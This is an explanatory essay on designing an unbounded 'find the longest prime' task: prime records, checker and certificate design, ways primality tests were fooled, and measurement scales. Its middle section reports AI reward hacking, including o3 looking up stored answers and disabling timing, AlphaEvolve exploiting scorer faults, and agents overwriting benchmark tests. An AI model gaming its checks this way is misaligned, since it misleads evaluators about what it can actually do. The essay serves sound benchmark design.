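| Primorial (all primes up to a limit multiplied together, plus or minus 1) | Limit 9,562,633, plus 1 | 4,151,498 | 2025 |
| Factorial (all whole numbers up to a limit multiplied together, plus or minus 1) | Limit 632,760, minus 1 | 3,395,992 | 2024 |
| Any prime proved by ECPP | 109,297 ones in a row | 109,297 | 2025 |
| ECPP, just above a power of two | 2^176,177 + 60,947 | 53,035 | 2025 |
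| ECPP, just above a power of ten | 10^50,000 + 65,859 | 50,001 | 2022 |

PrimePages' *Proth* lists the Proth record, and the November 2026 version of PrimePages' *Elliptic Curve Primality Proof* lists the ECPP records. Banning Mersenne primes cuts the best known answer to about a third of its length. Banning every kind of prime that has a quick proof cuts it to 109,297 digits, about 1/375 the length of Durant's prime.

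Enge reports in *Primality record with ECPP* that he and Paul Underwood needed about two years of work and 220 years of processor time to set the general record. The next longer string of ones that is probably prime has 270,343 digits, and Enge estimates that proving it prime would take 37 times as long, or about 66 years at the same rate.

### Version 3: no special forms

The table suggests a third version, which bans primes that can be proved prime quickly. This rules out submitting 2^216,091 − 1 from memory. Remembering a prime like 10^50,000 + 65,859 doesn't help either, because proving it prime would take far longer than an hour.

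But the ban is difficult to write. "No primes of the form *k*·2ⁿ + 1" would rule out every odd prime, as PrimePages' *Proth prime* points out, because you can subtract 1 from any odd prime and divide by 2 until you reach an odd number, which is *k*. The ban therefore has to apply only to primes where *k* is smaller than 2ⁿ. It also needs a separate clause for every other form with a quick proof. The designer also has to decide whether 109,297 ones in a row counts as a special form, since it looks like one but has no quick proof.

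Version 3 also depends entirely on the proof requirement to stop recall. If the test accepted probable primes, which a designer might want because proving an ordinary prime takes so much of the hour, a test-taker could recall the largest known one, a string of 8,177,207 ones. That number is as easy to remember as Durant's prime, and nobody has proved that it is prime.

### Version 4: a random beginning

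The fourth version replaces the ban with a requirement that the prime start with a random string of 50 digits. The solver first sees the string when the hour begins, and no later test reuses it.

There are 9 × 10⁴⁹ possible 50-digit strings, because the first digit cannot be 0. Even if a solver had memorised all 5,000 primes on the public list, the chance that any of them began with the right string would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁶. There are only 9,000 possible four-digit strings, so with one of those the same solver would have a good chance of finding a match.

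The rule makes every known record useless without mentioning Mersenne primes or any other form. It also leaves plenty of admissible answers. There are 10⁹⁵⁰ numbers of 1,000 digits that start with a given string, and about one in 2,300 of them is prime. There are even more such primes at greater lengths, so the task remains an unbounded-answer task. One string is about as hard as another, because the share of numbers that are prime depends almost entirely on their length.

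The straightforward method is to write the string, add any number of zeros, and test the odd numbers that follow until one is prime. Each extra zero lengthens the answer but slows the search.

### What a longer prime costs

PrimePages' *Top person sorted by score* ranks prime hunters using a rough estimate of the computation needed to find a prime. The estimate starts from the prime number theorem, by which about one in ln *n* of the numbers near *n* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The solver should therefore expect to go through about ln *n* numbers, which is about 2.3 × *d* if *n* has *d* digits.

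Testing one number takes a series of multiplications, and the length of the series is also roughly proportional to ln *n*. For example, a common test raises a small number to the power *n* − 1 by repeated squaring, and each squaring doubles the exponent. The last step is the cost of each multiplication. With the fastest methods this is about ln *n* · ln ln *n*, leaving out a factor that hardly changes for numbers of practical size. Multiplying the three quantities gives the cost of the whole search:

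ln *n* × ln *n* × (ln *n* · ln ln *n*) = (ln *n*)³ · ln ln *n*.

If the prime grows from 1,000 digits to 10,000, ln *n* grows from about 2,303 to 23,026, and the cubed part of the formula becomes 1,000 times larger. ln ln *n* grows from 7.74 to 10.04, a factor of about 1.3, so the search takes about 1,300 times as long. Eight times the computing time roughly doubles the number of digits, so a solver who can find a prime of 10,000 digits in an hour could expect to find one of about 19,600 digits in eight hours.

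EFF's next prize is $150,000 for a prime with a hundred million digits. By the same estimate, finding one should cost about 15 times as much as finding Durant's, or roughly $30 million at the same prices.

A skilled solver can greatly reduce the computing time without changing how it grows. Dividing each candidate by small primes first removes most of the composites. If the solver divides by all primes up to a million, only about 4 per cent of numbers survive, and near 10¹⁰⁰⁰ about one survivor in 94 is prime. A solver in a one-hour test has to decide when to stop dividing, because further division eventually takes more time than it saves. GIMPS faces the same trade-off, and chooses some of its limits by multiplying the chance of finding a factor by the time the skipped test would have taken, then subtracting the time spent looking.

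Luck also affects the result. A solver who tests as many candidates as it takes on average to find a prime still has a 37 per cent chance of finding none. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes three times as many tests, so to finish in the same hour, the solver must aim for a number about 30 per cent shorter. A sensible solver will save a shorter prime first and use the remaining time to try for a longer one. The designer can reduce the effect of luck by giving each solver several strings and taking the median result.

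None of this includes the proof. For an ordinary prime, the computing time for an ECPP proof grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of digits, so for long primes it soon exceeds that of the search. In Enge's timings, a non-parallel version of his program took 15 minutes for a proof at 2,000 digits and 210 minutes at 4,000, which suggests a limit of a little under 3,000 digits for one hour on one core. A parallel version on 128 cores took 51 minutes at 5,000 digits and 220 at 10,000. The choice of machine therefore affects the scores greatly, although using 128 times as many cores only about doubles the number of digits that can be handled in the same time.

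### A shortcut that survives

The random string prevents a solver from relying on a memorized prime, but the solver can still use Proth's theorem by choosing *k* so that *k*·2ⁿ + 1 starts with the right digits. Suppose the string is 57 and the prime should have five digits. With *n* = 8, the number is *k* × 256 + 1, and it lies between 57,000 and 57,999 when *k* is 223, 224, 225 or 226. The theorem requires *k* to be odd, and the first odd value gives 223 × 256 + 1 = 57,089, which is prime. The solver can prove this with Proth's theorem because 223 is smaller than 256.

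The same method works with a string of 50 digits. For a prime of 10,000 digits, the solver could take *n* = 33,033. About 1.2 million consecutive values of *k*, each 56 or 57 digits long, then give numbers that start with the string. Half of those values are odd, and about 50 of the odd ones should give a prime. This assumes that numbers of the form *k*·2ⁿ + 1 are prime as often as other odd numbers of the same size. Nobody has proved that, but it agrees with a conjecture recorded by MathWorld that the number of suitable *k* below 2ⁿ is about 2ⁿ/(2*n* ln 2).

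Proth numbers give a very large advantage when the rules require a proof. Enge expected his non-parallel program to need close to a week to prove that an ordinary 10,000-digit number is prime. For a Proth number of that length, the test that finds the prime can also prove it in seconds. A solver who knows this can spend the whole hour searching, while a solver who has to prove ordinary primes will stay below 3,000 digits. The advantage would be far smaller if the checker accepted probable primes, because ordinary numbers would not need the slow proof either.

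The designer must decide whether noticing the shortcut is part of the ability under test. It probably is if the aim is to see how well a solver chooses a method under a time limit. To use the shortcut, the solver must know a theorem, realise it applies to an unfamiliar problem, and work out the right range for *k*. The case for allowing it weakens once the test becomes well known, because later solvers can remember the shortcut even though they cannot remember the answer. The test would then mostly compare how efficiently solvers program the search.

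A test of the search for ordinary primes must rule out the shortcut. Fixing nearly all of the digits works better than banning *k*·2ⁿ + 1, because a solver could get around the ban by using powers of 3 in a similar way. The designer publishes a random sequence of digits that can be extended to any length, and every answer must match it except in the last ten digits. This leaves 10 billion candidates at each length, of which more than 400,000 should be prime at 10,000 digits, but a solver can no longer choose a number for which *N* − 1 has convenient factors. Among 10 billion consecutive numbers, the highest power of two that divides *N* − 1 will be around 2³³, which is far too small for Proth's theorem.

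### The task in full

The version below allows the shortcut and requires a proof.

> **Find a long prime with a given beginning**
>
> 1. You will receive a string of 50 random digits that does not start with 0. Find a prime number that begins with this string. A longer prime beats a shorter one, and primes of equal length tie.
> 2. You have 60 minutes from the moment you receive the string. You may use one processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory, with no network connection.
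> 3. The machine has a C compiler, Python, the arithmetic library GMP and the number theory program PARI/GP. You may write any other software you need during the 60 minutes.
> 4. Submit one file containing every digit of a single whole number. The checker does not accept formulas, or programs that would print the number.
> 5. Submit a second file containing a proof that the number is prime. This must be either values of *k*, *n* and *a* that satisfy Proth's theorem, or an elliptic curve certificate in PARI/GP's format. A probable prime without a proof scores 0.
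> 6. The prime may have any form, including *k*·2ⁿ + 1.
> 7. You may submit as many pairs of files as you like before the time runs out. Your result is the number of digits in the longest prime that the checker accepts, or 0 if it accepts none.
> 8. You will attempt the task five times, with a new string and a freshly reset machine each time. Your raw score is the median of the five results.

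## How is an answer checked, and how have checkers been fooled?

The checker for this task has no answer key, because nobody knows the longest prime a solver could find in the hour. It must determine from the submitted files alone whether a number is prime. If it wrongly rejects a prime, the solver loses some digits and can try another. A mistake in an ordinary exam's answer key affects one question, but if this checker wrongly accepts one kind of composite, the solver may be able to submit composites of that kind at any length and raise the score without limit.

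Only the longest accepted number counts, so one wrong acceptance can determine the score for the whole attempt. Taking the median of five attempts protects against a one-off fault, such as a memory error, but not against a fault that a solver can exploit in every attempt.

Evaluators still like such tasks because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) calls this difference the generator–verifier gap. Its benchmark, HorizonMath, contains problems that require hard mathematical discovery but have answers a program can check by fixed rules.

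### What a probable-prime test does

The simplest test comes from Fermat's little theorem. If *N* is prime and does not divide *a*, then *a* raised to the power *N* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *N*. A tester picks a value of *a*, called the base, and computes the remainder. Any remainder other than 1 proves that *N* is composite, but a remainder of 1 does not prove that *N* is prime, because some composites give it too. The number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, gives 1 for every base that shares no factor with it. There are infinitely many such composites, called Carmichael numbers.

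The Miller–Rabin test detects them by checking how the calculation reaches 1. The tester writes *N* − 1 as 2ᵉ × *d*, where *d* is odd, raises *a* to the power *d*, and then squares the result *e* times, keeping only the remainder at each step. If *N* is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and *N* − 1, so the sequence must start with 1 or contain *N* − 1. For 561 and base 2, *d* is 35 and the remainders are 263, 166, 67, 1 and 1. The square of 67 leaves 1, which could not happen if 561 were prime.

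An odd composite above 9 passes the test for at most a quarter of the possible bases. If the tester picks *k* bases independently and at random, the composite passes all of them with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. Forty bases reduce this bound to 2⁻⁸⁰, or about one in 10²⁴. More bases reduce it further, but the computer can also fail. According to *Too good to be true* (2016), the probability that a stray cosmic ray alters the program so that it accepts composites is much greater than 2⁻¹²⁸, the bound for 64 bases. After 64 bases, repeating the test on a second machine is therefore more useful than trying another base.

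### When the submitter can predict the bases

The bound of 4⁻ᵏ holds for every odd composite, however carefully chosen, but only if the bases are random. If a checker always uses base 2, every number of the form 2ᵖ − 1, where *p* is an odd prime, will pass. Dividing 2ᵖ by 2ᵖ − 1 leaves a remainder of 1, and for these numbers *d* is a multiple of *p*, so 2 to the power *d* also leaves 1. The numbers that pass include the composites 2,047, which is 2¹¹ − 1, and 2^1,000,003 − 1, which has 301,031 digits. A solver could submit such numbers at any length the checker could handle, without having to search for them. The random beginning in the prime task would exclude nearly all of them, but a task that accepted any prime would not have this protection.

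Adding more fixed bases helps only up to a point. *Bridging Number-Theoretic Primality Testing And Algorithmic Optimization* (2026) notes that using the first 12 primes as bases always gives the right result for numbers of up to 64 bits, or about 20 digits. For longer numbers, people can construct composites that pass. Alcantarilla Sánchez, Cottaar and colleagues (2026), in *Ours go to 211*, cite a composite that passes Miller–Rabin for the first 12 primes. They also constructed one that passes a related test, Solovay–Strassen, for the first 47 primes, by multiplying together smaller composites that already passed for many bases. Solovay–Strassen is weaker, since up to half of all bases can fail to detect a composite.

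Predictable bases have been a flaw in widely used software. Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018), in *Prime and Prejudice*, tried to fool the primality tests in a range of cryptographic libraries, where a false prime can let an eavesdropper recover secret keys. They also tested GNU GMP, the arithmetic library that the prime task supplies to solvers. Version 6.1.2 picked its bases with a random-number generator that always started from the same state, so the bases depended only on the number under test. The researchers built a 1,024-bit composite that this version always accepted as prime with up to 15 bases, the recommended minimum. Several other libraries drew their bases from a fixed list of primes, and some composites passed their tests no matter how many bases the user requested.

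OpenSSL used random bases but too few of them. Its documentation gave a failure rate below 2⁻⁸⁰, which is correct for random numbers. Long random composites hardly ever pass even one round, so OpenSSL ran fewer rounds on longer numbers. But a hostile submitter can choose which number to submit, so the relevant measure is the worst-case error, which *From Worst to Average Case to Incremental Search Bounds* (2024) defines as the highest probability with which any composite passes. Albrecht and colleagues constructed 2,048-bit composites that OpenSSL accepted with probability 1/16. In a task that allows unlimited submissions, as the prime task does, a solver with such a composite would need about 16 tries on average to get it accepted.

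They recommend the Baillie–PSW test, which combines one round of Miller–Rabin with a test of a different type. Nobody has found a composite that passes it or proved that none exists. They recommend it only for numbers of up to a few thousand bits, or roughly a thousand digits, and a good solver should reach far larger numbers in the prime task. *A Performant Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing* presents a test that is right with probability at least 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸ for any input. It is also 17 per cent faster than OpenSSL's default on random 1,024-bit odd numbers, so speed is little reason to use a weaker test.

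### How a certificate moves the work to the solver

Passing the Miller–Rabin test with random bases never proves that a number is prime. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, a checker can turn the test into a proof by trying enough bases. According to *On a Modification of the Agrawal-Biswas Primality Test* (2018), the running time then grows roughly as (log *N*)⁴ instead of (log *N*)². For a 10,000-digit number, the extra factor of (log *N*)² is around 500 million.

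A task can avoid this by requiring the solver to supply a certificate, which is data that lets the checker confirm the result with a much shorter calculation. The checker doesn't have to trust the solver, because a false certificate fails the check.

For a Proth number, the certificate consists of *k*, *n* and *a*. The checker confirms that *k*·2ⁿ + 1 equals the submitted number and that the three values satisfy the conditions of Proth's theorem. Without the first check, a solver could attach a valid certificate for 13 to any number.

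Each link in an elliptic curve certificate gives a curve, a point on it, and a number *q* that is larger than (*N*^(1/4) + 1)² but usually smaller than *N*. The checker confirms that adding *q* copies of the point together gives the curve's zero point. If *q* is prime, this can happen only on a curve with at least *q* points. If *N* were composite, it would have a prime factor *p* no larger than its square root, and the same calculation would work on the curve modulo *p*. But by Hasse's theorem, that curve has at most (√*p* + 1)² points, which is fewer than *q*. So if *q* is prime, *N* is too, and the checker uses the next link to test *q* in the same way.

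The table compares the work of finding, proving and checking. A "test" is one Miller–Rabin calculation with one base, or another of about the same size. The growth rates leave out slowly changing factors.

| Work | Who does it | Growth with *d* digits | At 10,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a probable prime | Solver | *d*³ | About 940 tests, after dividing by primes up to a million |
| Checking it with 40 random bases | Checker | *d*² | 40 tests |
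| Proving a Proth number prime | Solver | *d*² | Almost nothing extra, since the search test can also be the proof |
| Checking a Proth certificate | Checker | *d*² | 1 test |
| Making an elliptic curve certificate | Solver | *d*⁴ | Close to a week on one core |
| Checking an elliptic curve certificate | Checker | At most about *d*³ | Much less than making it |

The estimate in the last row comes from the chain. The number of links grows no faster than the number of digits, and the work for each link grows roughly as the square of the number of digits.

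For a Proth number, a certificate is better for both the solver and the checker than 40 random bases. For an ordinary prime, a certificate takes the solver a great deal of work and only removes an error probability of 2⁻⁸⁰, which is already smaller than the chance of a hardware fault. EFF requires a proof for its prizes, but a designer who wants to test the search for ordinary primes could reasonably accept random bases instead. The checker would have to draw them after receiving the number, from a source the solver cannot predict. A certificate doesn't need this precaution because checking it involves no random choices.

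### Approximate measurements

A prime checker works with whole numbers, which a computer can handle exactly. Many other tasks involve areas, distances or running times, which the checker can only approximate. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that raised the kissing record in eleven dimensions, has repeatedly run into problems with such approximations. Its language model rewrites programs, a scoring program rates the results, and the higher-scoring programs become the starting point for the next round. This process favours anything that raises the score, including a fault in the measurement.

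*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" that arose while testing the system on 67 mathematical problems. In the first problem the researchers attempted, the system could propose any function, and the scoring program estimated areas under curves by numerical integration, which uses the function's values at a limited number of points. The system always ended up with a highly irregular function that this method measured wrongly, which produced impossibly high scores. The researchers say that if they tried again, they would allow only functions made of flat steps of a fixed width.

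Another fault was in how the scoring program measured an area. The problem asks how few triangles a network can contain for each density of links. The system supplied 100 networks, and the program plotted each as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which the system had to make as small as possible. But the true boundary bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points can run below it, where no network can exist. The system spaced its points to cut off as much of the bulge as it could. The researchers noticed because its area was smaller than the proven minimum, a check they would not have had for an unsolved problem. They then replaced the straight lines with lines that could never fall below the true curve, and the system converged on the right answer.

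Tolerances cause similar trouble. Computers usually round coordinates, so spheres that should just touch may appear to overlap slightly. For kissing numbers, the researchers accepted arrangements whose total overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰, because simple mathematical results could then prove that an exact arrangement existed. For the problem of spreading points evenly over a sphere, they accepted an error below 10⁻⁸ and left the proof that an exact solution lies nearby to future work. An answer accepted within a tolerance is only a good candidate until a theorem shows that an exact solution exists.

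Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors, but it is slower and can restrict the answers. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast checker that used rounded numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions. For another, they needed to test whether points lay exactly on lines, so they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This excludes some arrangements that cannot be drawn on a whole-number grid. A designer can often use the fast checker during the search and the exact one for the final score.

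### When the answer is a program

When an answer is a program rather than a number, the checker usually has to run it, and the program may then interfere with the checking. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for faults like this in ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. In seven, a passing result did not reliably show that the agent had completed the task. Seven had faults that could let an agent pass without the ability under test, or make a task impossible. All ten had gaps in how they reported results.

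KernelBench, for example, asks for short programs that run on graphics processors. It left reference answers in the processor's memory, where a submitted program could find them. Its tests also varied the numbers in the input but never its size or arrangement in memory, so programs that would fail on other inputs still passed. The audit estimates that this second fault raised the share of apparently correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, an agent could replace the password-protected test files with tests that always passed, and score 100 per cent without doing any of the jobs.

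A checker can also score an agent too low. OSWorld, which tests how well agents operate a computer, relied on websites that later changed, which lowered one agent's score on the web-browser tasks by 28 points. Most of these benchmarks mark each task as passed or failed, so no fault can push a score above 100 per cent. A task that scores speed has no such cap, because if a program stops the clock too early, the measured time can be close to zero and the apparent speed almost unlimited.

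OpenAI's model o3 fooled a scoring system in an example from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring system had already calculated the correct answer. The model's program looked up that answer and prevented the system from measuring the real running time, so the program appeared both correct and almost infinitely fast.

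### How often AI agents cheat

METR measured how often an early version of o3 cheated on two collections of tasks. HCAST consists of software tasks, many of them pass or fail, and caps every score at 1. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems in which the agent tries to get the best result it can. The model cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST and about 30 per cent of runs on RE-Bench, more than 43 times as often. On one RE-Bench task it cheated in every run.

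The open-ended scores may not be the cause. On RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to get around and may have given the model the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and different software connected the model to them. METR also searched for cheating differently. On RE-Bench its staff inspected runs with abnormally high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating. On HCAST they read only the runs that another language model had flagged. The more thorough search on RE-Bench could therefore explain some of the gap, although a factor of 43 is a lot to explain that way.

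Asking o3 not to cheat hardly helped. METR added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times, and the model still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR asked it whether one such plan matched what the user wanted, it answered "no" all ten times. METR knows of only one human tester who did anything similar, though it paid testers for high scores. Human testers had simpler ways to cheat, however, such as starting the clock late. Because o3 is now an old model, these rates are weak evidence about current systems, but designers should still not rely on asking a model not to cheat.

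### Separation, ceilings and human review

In the prime task, the checker can be completely isolated from the solver. It can run on a different machine after the hour has ended, reading two files and running nothing the solver wrote. It also needs limits on file size and checking time so an enormous submission cannot stall it. The solver may even read the checker's source code, since knowing how the certificate works doesn't help anyone make a composite number pass.

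A task whose answer is a program needs more care. Zhu and colleagues recommend isolating agents from the correct answers and clearing everything left over from one task before the next begins. Hiding the scoring program may also help, if its visibility was part of the problem on RE-Bench. But a solver can learn about a hidden checker by submitting answers and seeing which pass. In *Fooling primality tests on smartcards*, Sedlacek, Jancar and Svenda (2020) tested the cards as black boxes, without relying on seeing their code. Hiding the score itself would make many open-ended tasks much harder, because solvers use it to improve their work.

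A limit on plausible results can catch faults that nobody anticipated. In eleven dimensions no arrangement can have more than 868 touching spheres, so a score of 869 must come from an error. Hardware also sets limits, since a program cannot finish before the machine has had time to read its input. In a one-hour prime search, a single test of a long enough number would take the whole hour. An even longer number with a valid certificate would still be prime, but the solver probably had help from outside the budget, which no certificate can show.

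A ceiling justifies automatic rejection only if it has been proven. In a problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew exactly which values were possible, but AlphaEvolve's results contradicted this. They were wrong because they had overlooked a consequence of one of the problem's conditions, and another mathematician later proved the two inequalities that the results had suggested. If they had programmed their belief into the checker, it would have rejected a correct discovery.

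A person should therefore look at any result that passes a ceiling or breaks a record. Few results do, so this takes little work, but it misses cheating that produces an ordinary score. METR tried both its detection methods on a set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Checking the abnormally high scores found three cases of cheating and the language model found four, for a total of five distinct cases.

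Reviewers can also disagree about whether an agent cheated. On one task, agents often wrote code to read the answers to a programming contest, wrongly assuming that the answers were there. METR counted this as cheating but was not sure that it should. A reviewer can check a record prime by running different software on another machine, but checking a surprisingly fast program may require reading the code closely and knowing the field well enough to tell a clever method from a trick. METR expects this to become harder as models improve.

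## On what scale should the size of an answer be measured?

Once the checker has accepted a prime, the designer has to decide how to score it. Suppose a solver finds a prime with 50,000 digits, and the best known answer has 100,000. The solver's prime is half as good as the best if you compare the number of digits, but other comparisons are just as easy to make.

Dividing the shorter prime by the longer one gives a decimal with at least 49,999 zeros after the point. Finding the shorter prime took about 0.12 times as much work as finding the longer one, if the work of a prime search is estimated as (ln *n*)³ · ln ln *n*. The base-10 logarithms of their lengths are 4.70 and 5, a ratio of about 0.94.

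| Scale | Score of the 50,000-digit prime | Length of a prime that would score 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the prime | Practically 0 | 99,999 or 100,000 digits |
| Estimated search cost | 0.12 | About 80,000 digits |
| Number of digits | 0.50 | 50,000 digits |
| Logarithm of the number of digits | 0.94 | About 316 digits |

"Half as good as the best" therefore has no meaning until the designer chooses a scale. A solver must nearly match the record to be half as good when answers are measured by value, but needs only one call to a mathematics library when they are measured by the logarithm of the length.

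### Which comparisons a scale supports

All four scales rank any two primes in the same order, but how much better one prime scores than the other depends on the scale. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the comparisons they support.

An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, shows only order, so you can replace its numbers with any others that keep the same order. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences also mean the same thing anywhere on the scale, but the zero is a convention. A ratio scale, such as length, also has an absolute zero. You can change its unit from inches to feet, but you can't move the zero, so it makes sense to call one length twice another.

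Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned this into a test. A numerical statement is meaningful only if it stays true or false under every change that the scale allows. For example, 110 °F is 1.10 times 100 °F, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 43.3 and 37.8, and their ratio is 1.15, so "1.10 times as hot" is not meaningful. Ratios of temperature differences pass the test because they are the same in Fahrenheit and Celsius.

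The number of digits is a ratio scale, because changing the unit does not change the ratio of two lengths. The two primes have 50,000 and 100,000 decimal digits, or about 166,000 and 332,000 binary digits, and the ratio is 0.50 in both cases. The logarithm of the length is not a ratio scale. The ratio of the logarithms is 0.94 if you count in single decimal digits, 0.85 if you count in thousands of digits, and 0 if you count in blocks of 50,000 digits, because the shorter length is then 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The difference between the logarithms is the same in every unit, and it shows that one prime is twice as long as the other. A designer who wants a logarithmic scale should therefore report how many doublings separate an answer from the record, rather than a fraction of the record.

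Dividing an answer's size by that of the best known answer makes sense only if zero is meaningful on the scale, and for some tasks it isn't. In physics, for example, the zero of potential energy is often arbitrary. If the task is to find the arrangement with the lowest energy, and the best known one has an energy of −100, an arrangement at −90 seems to be 90 per cent as good. Adding 80 to every energy changes nothing physical, but it moves the best known arrangement to −20 and the other to −10, which lowers the score to 50 per cent.

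The size of the difference between two answers also depends on the scale. Measured by length, the step from 50,000 to 75,000 digits equals the step from 75,000 to 100,000. Measured by search effort, the second step is twice as large as the first, and measured by the logarithm of the length, it is about 30 per cent smaller.

The choice of scale matters once a designer averages several results. Suppose one solver finds a prime of 60,000 digits in each of two attempts, while another finds one of 20,000 and one of 90,000. The first solver's average length is higher, at 60,000 digits against 55,000. Measured by the computation needed to find the primes, the second solver's average is about 1.8 times as high. Stevens pointed out that the median falls on the same result under any change of scale that preserves order. The prime task takes the median of five attempts, so the same attempt supplies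 the result on all four scales.

Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who build Stevens's scheme into statistical software ignore both the early criticisms of it and decades of work on data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often leads to useful results. Suppes and Zinnes showed that whether an operation such as addition is meaningful depends on the whole statement, not just on the scale. You can't meaningfully say that two days' temperatures add up to more than a third day's, but you can say that January was warmer on average than February, even though averaging involves adding. A designer can still use the basic idea as a quick check, by restating a score in another unit and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

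### Length compared with the record

The length-relative score in the example is 0.50, because the answer has half as many digits as the best known one. Every extra digit adds the same amount to the score, although each one takes more computing as the prime grows. Going from 0.50 to 1 takes about 8.5 times as much computing.

The score is therefore not very sensitive to computing power. A solver whose program searches 8.5 times as fast as another's can expect only twice the score, whereas scoring by the amount of search required would give 8.5 times the score. Scoring by length suits a designer who can't fully control the hardware and doesn't want it to dominate the results. The amount of search is a better scale if the designer wants to measure the program's speed.

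In code golf, by contrast, smaller is better, because players try to write the shortest program that does a given job. The website code.golf scores a solution by dividing the length of the shortest known solution by the length of the player's own and multiplying by 1,000. On one task about prime numbers, the shortest solutions, written in the languages J and K, are 13 bytes long (a byte holds one ordinary typed character) and earn 1,000 points. The best Python solution has 44 bytes and earns 13/44 of that, or 295 points. The best Fortran solution has 56 bytes and earns 232.

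In code golf, a program twice the record length earns half the points, just as a prime half the record length does in a prime search. But the code golf score divides by the player's own length, so the same saving is worth much more near the record. On a list that compares only Fortran solutions, code.golf gives 3 points for 20,699 characters and 9 points for 6,076, so removing more than 14,000 characters gains 6 points. Going from 59 characters to 56 gains 51 points.

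The result also depends on whether the record is for one language or for all languages. The 56-character Fortran solution earns 1,000 points among Fortran solutions. For the prime task, code.golf ranks a 44-character Python solution from an account run by AI agents first in Python and 112th overall.

Short programs can be hard to read, and players of Cody, a programming game that also scores solutions by size, complained about the scoring. MathWorks' *scoring in cody* (2012) replied that shorter code is generally better if other things, such as readability, are equal, and that Cody is just a game. A size score doesn't measure those other things.

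### Length compared with the program

"Length-relative" can also mean the length of a result divided by the length of the program that produced it. *Largest finite output*, a challenge on the community site Codidact, uses this score, with program length measured in bytes. It asks for a program that prints the longest possible finite text of known length, and programs compete only against others in the same language.

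Dividing by the program's length does almost nothing to limit the scores. Suppose a 50-byte program prints 10¹⁰⁰ characters and a 100-byte program prints 10²⁰⁰. Dividing by twice the length halves the longer program's relative score, but it still wins by a factor of 5 × 10⁹⁹. The gaps can be far larger. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that the run lengths in the latest busy beaver record are physically impossible to write out in standard notation. With unlimited time, then, the challenge is another contest to name the biggest number.

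Requiring the output to be a known prime limits the score, but the score then has little to do with finding primes. *A small C program to print the biggest prime number* (Bellard, 2024) presents a 447-byte program that prints every digit of Luke Durant's record prime, or about 91,777 digits per byte. The program computes the number directly in base 10, using repeated squaring and fast multiplication, but the exponent is built in, so it doesn't search for anything. In the calculator language *bc*, the 13-byte expression 2^136279841-1 gives the same number at about 3.2 million digits per byte, so changing the language raises the score about 34 times.

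The ratio works better when everyone has to produce the same output. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) is a benchmark that gives AI models a sequence of data and asks for a short program that prints it. It measures how often the programs are correct and how much they compress the data. The name comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. A shortest program always exists, so a model can't raise its score without limit, and it can compress the data only by finding a pattern. The researchers still had to choose how to encode the programs when measuring their length, and the overall compression depended heavily on that choice. A simple code that treated the options in their small programming language as equally likely did better than gzip, a standard compression tool.

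### How PrimePages combines many primes

A prime hunter may have found dozens of primes of different lengths, and a ranking has to combine them into one score. PrimePages scores each prime *n* on its list by (ln *n*)³ · ln ln *n*, an estimate of the computing needed to find it, and adds up the scores of each person's primes.

Adding up digits would give a very different ranking. PrimePages points out that one prime of 100,000,000 digits is much harder to find than "quite a few" of 100,000 digits. Under the formula, it takes about 1.6 billion of the shorter primes to match the longer one, rather than the 1,000 it would take if digits were added up.

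If three people find a prime together, each gets a third of its score. The total for the prime stays the same however many people share it, so adding names creates no extra credit. PrimePages lists the shares as fractions of a prime. For example, near rank 981 it credits Nicholas Glover with 0.5 of a prime and a score of 39.1453.

These scores are small because PrimePages takes the natural logarithm of each person's total, to narrow the range. The order of adding and taking logarithms matters. In the running example, the 50,000-digit prime scores 37.4 after the logarithm, and the 100,000-digit prime scores 39.6. If PrimePages took logarithms first and then added, two of the shorter primes would beat the longer one with 74.8. Because it adds first, nine of the shorter primes are needed to beat the longer one.

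A single large prime can therefore count for more than many smaller ones. In one version of the list, PrimePages ranks Karsten Klopffleisch 48th with one prime and a score of 50.5009, just ahead of Florian Piesker, who has 114 primes and a score of 50.4997.

The logarithm leaves the order of the totals unchanged but makes the gaps between them look tiny. Wes Hewitt, in 41st place, scored 50.7077, and Daniel Silva, in 60th, scored 50.3804. The scores differ by less than 1 per cent, although Hewitt's total before the logarithm is about 39 per cent larger. Glover's score is 77 per cent of Hewitt's, but Hewitt's total is about 105,000 times Glover's. As with the logarithm of the length, only the differences between these scores have a clear meaning.

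PrimePages also publishes a normalised version, which divides by the current score of the 5,000th prime on the list "to make sense of the score values". If the division comes before any logarithm, a normalised score of 1 equals one prime that has only just qualified. With the 5,000th prime at 923,120 digits, as it was in June 2026, Durant's record prime scores about 110,000. Dividing by the largest prime instead would give a newly qualified prime a score of about 0.000009, and every new record would shrink everybody's score. The choice of divisor affects only how easy the scores are to read. They stay on a ratio scale, so a person with three times another's score has three times that score whichever divisor is used.

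### Effort or usefulness?

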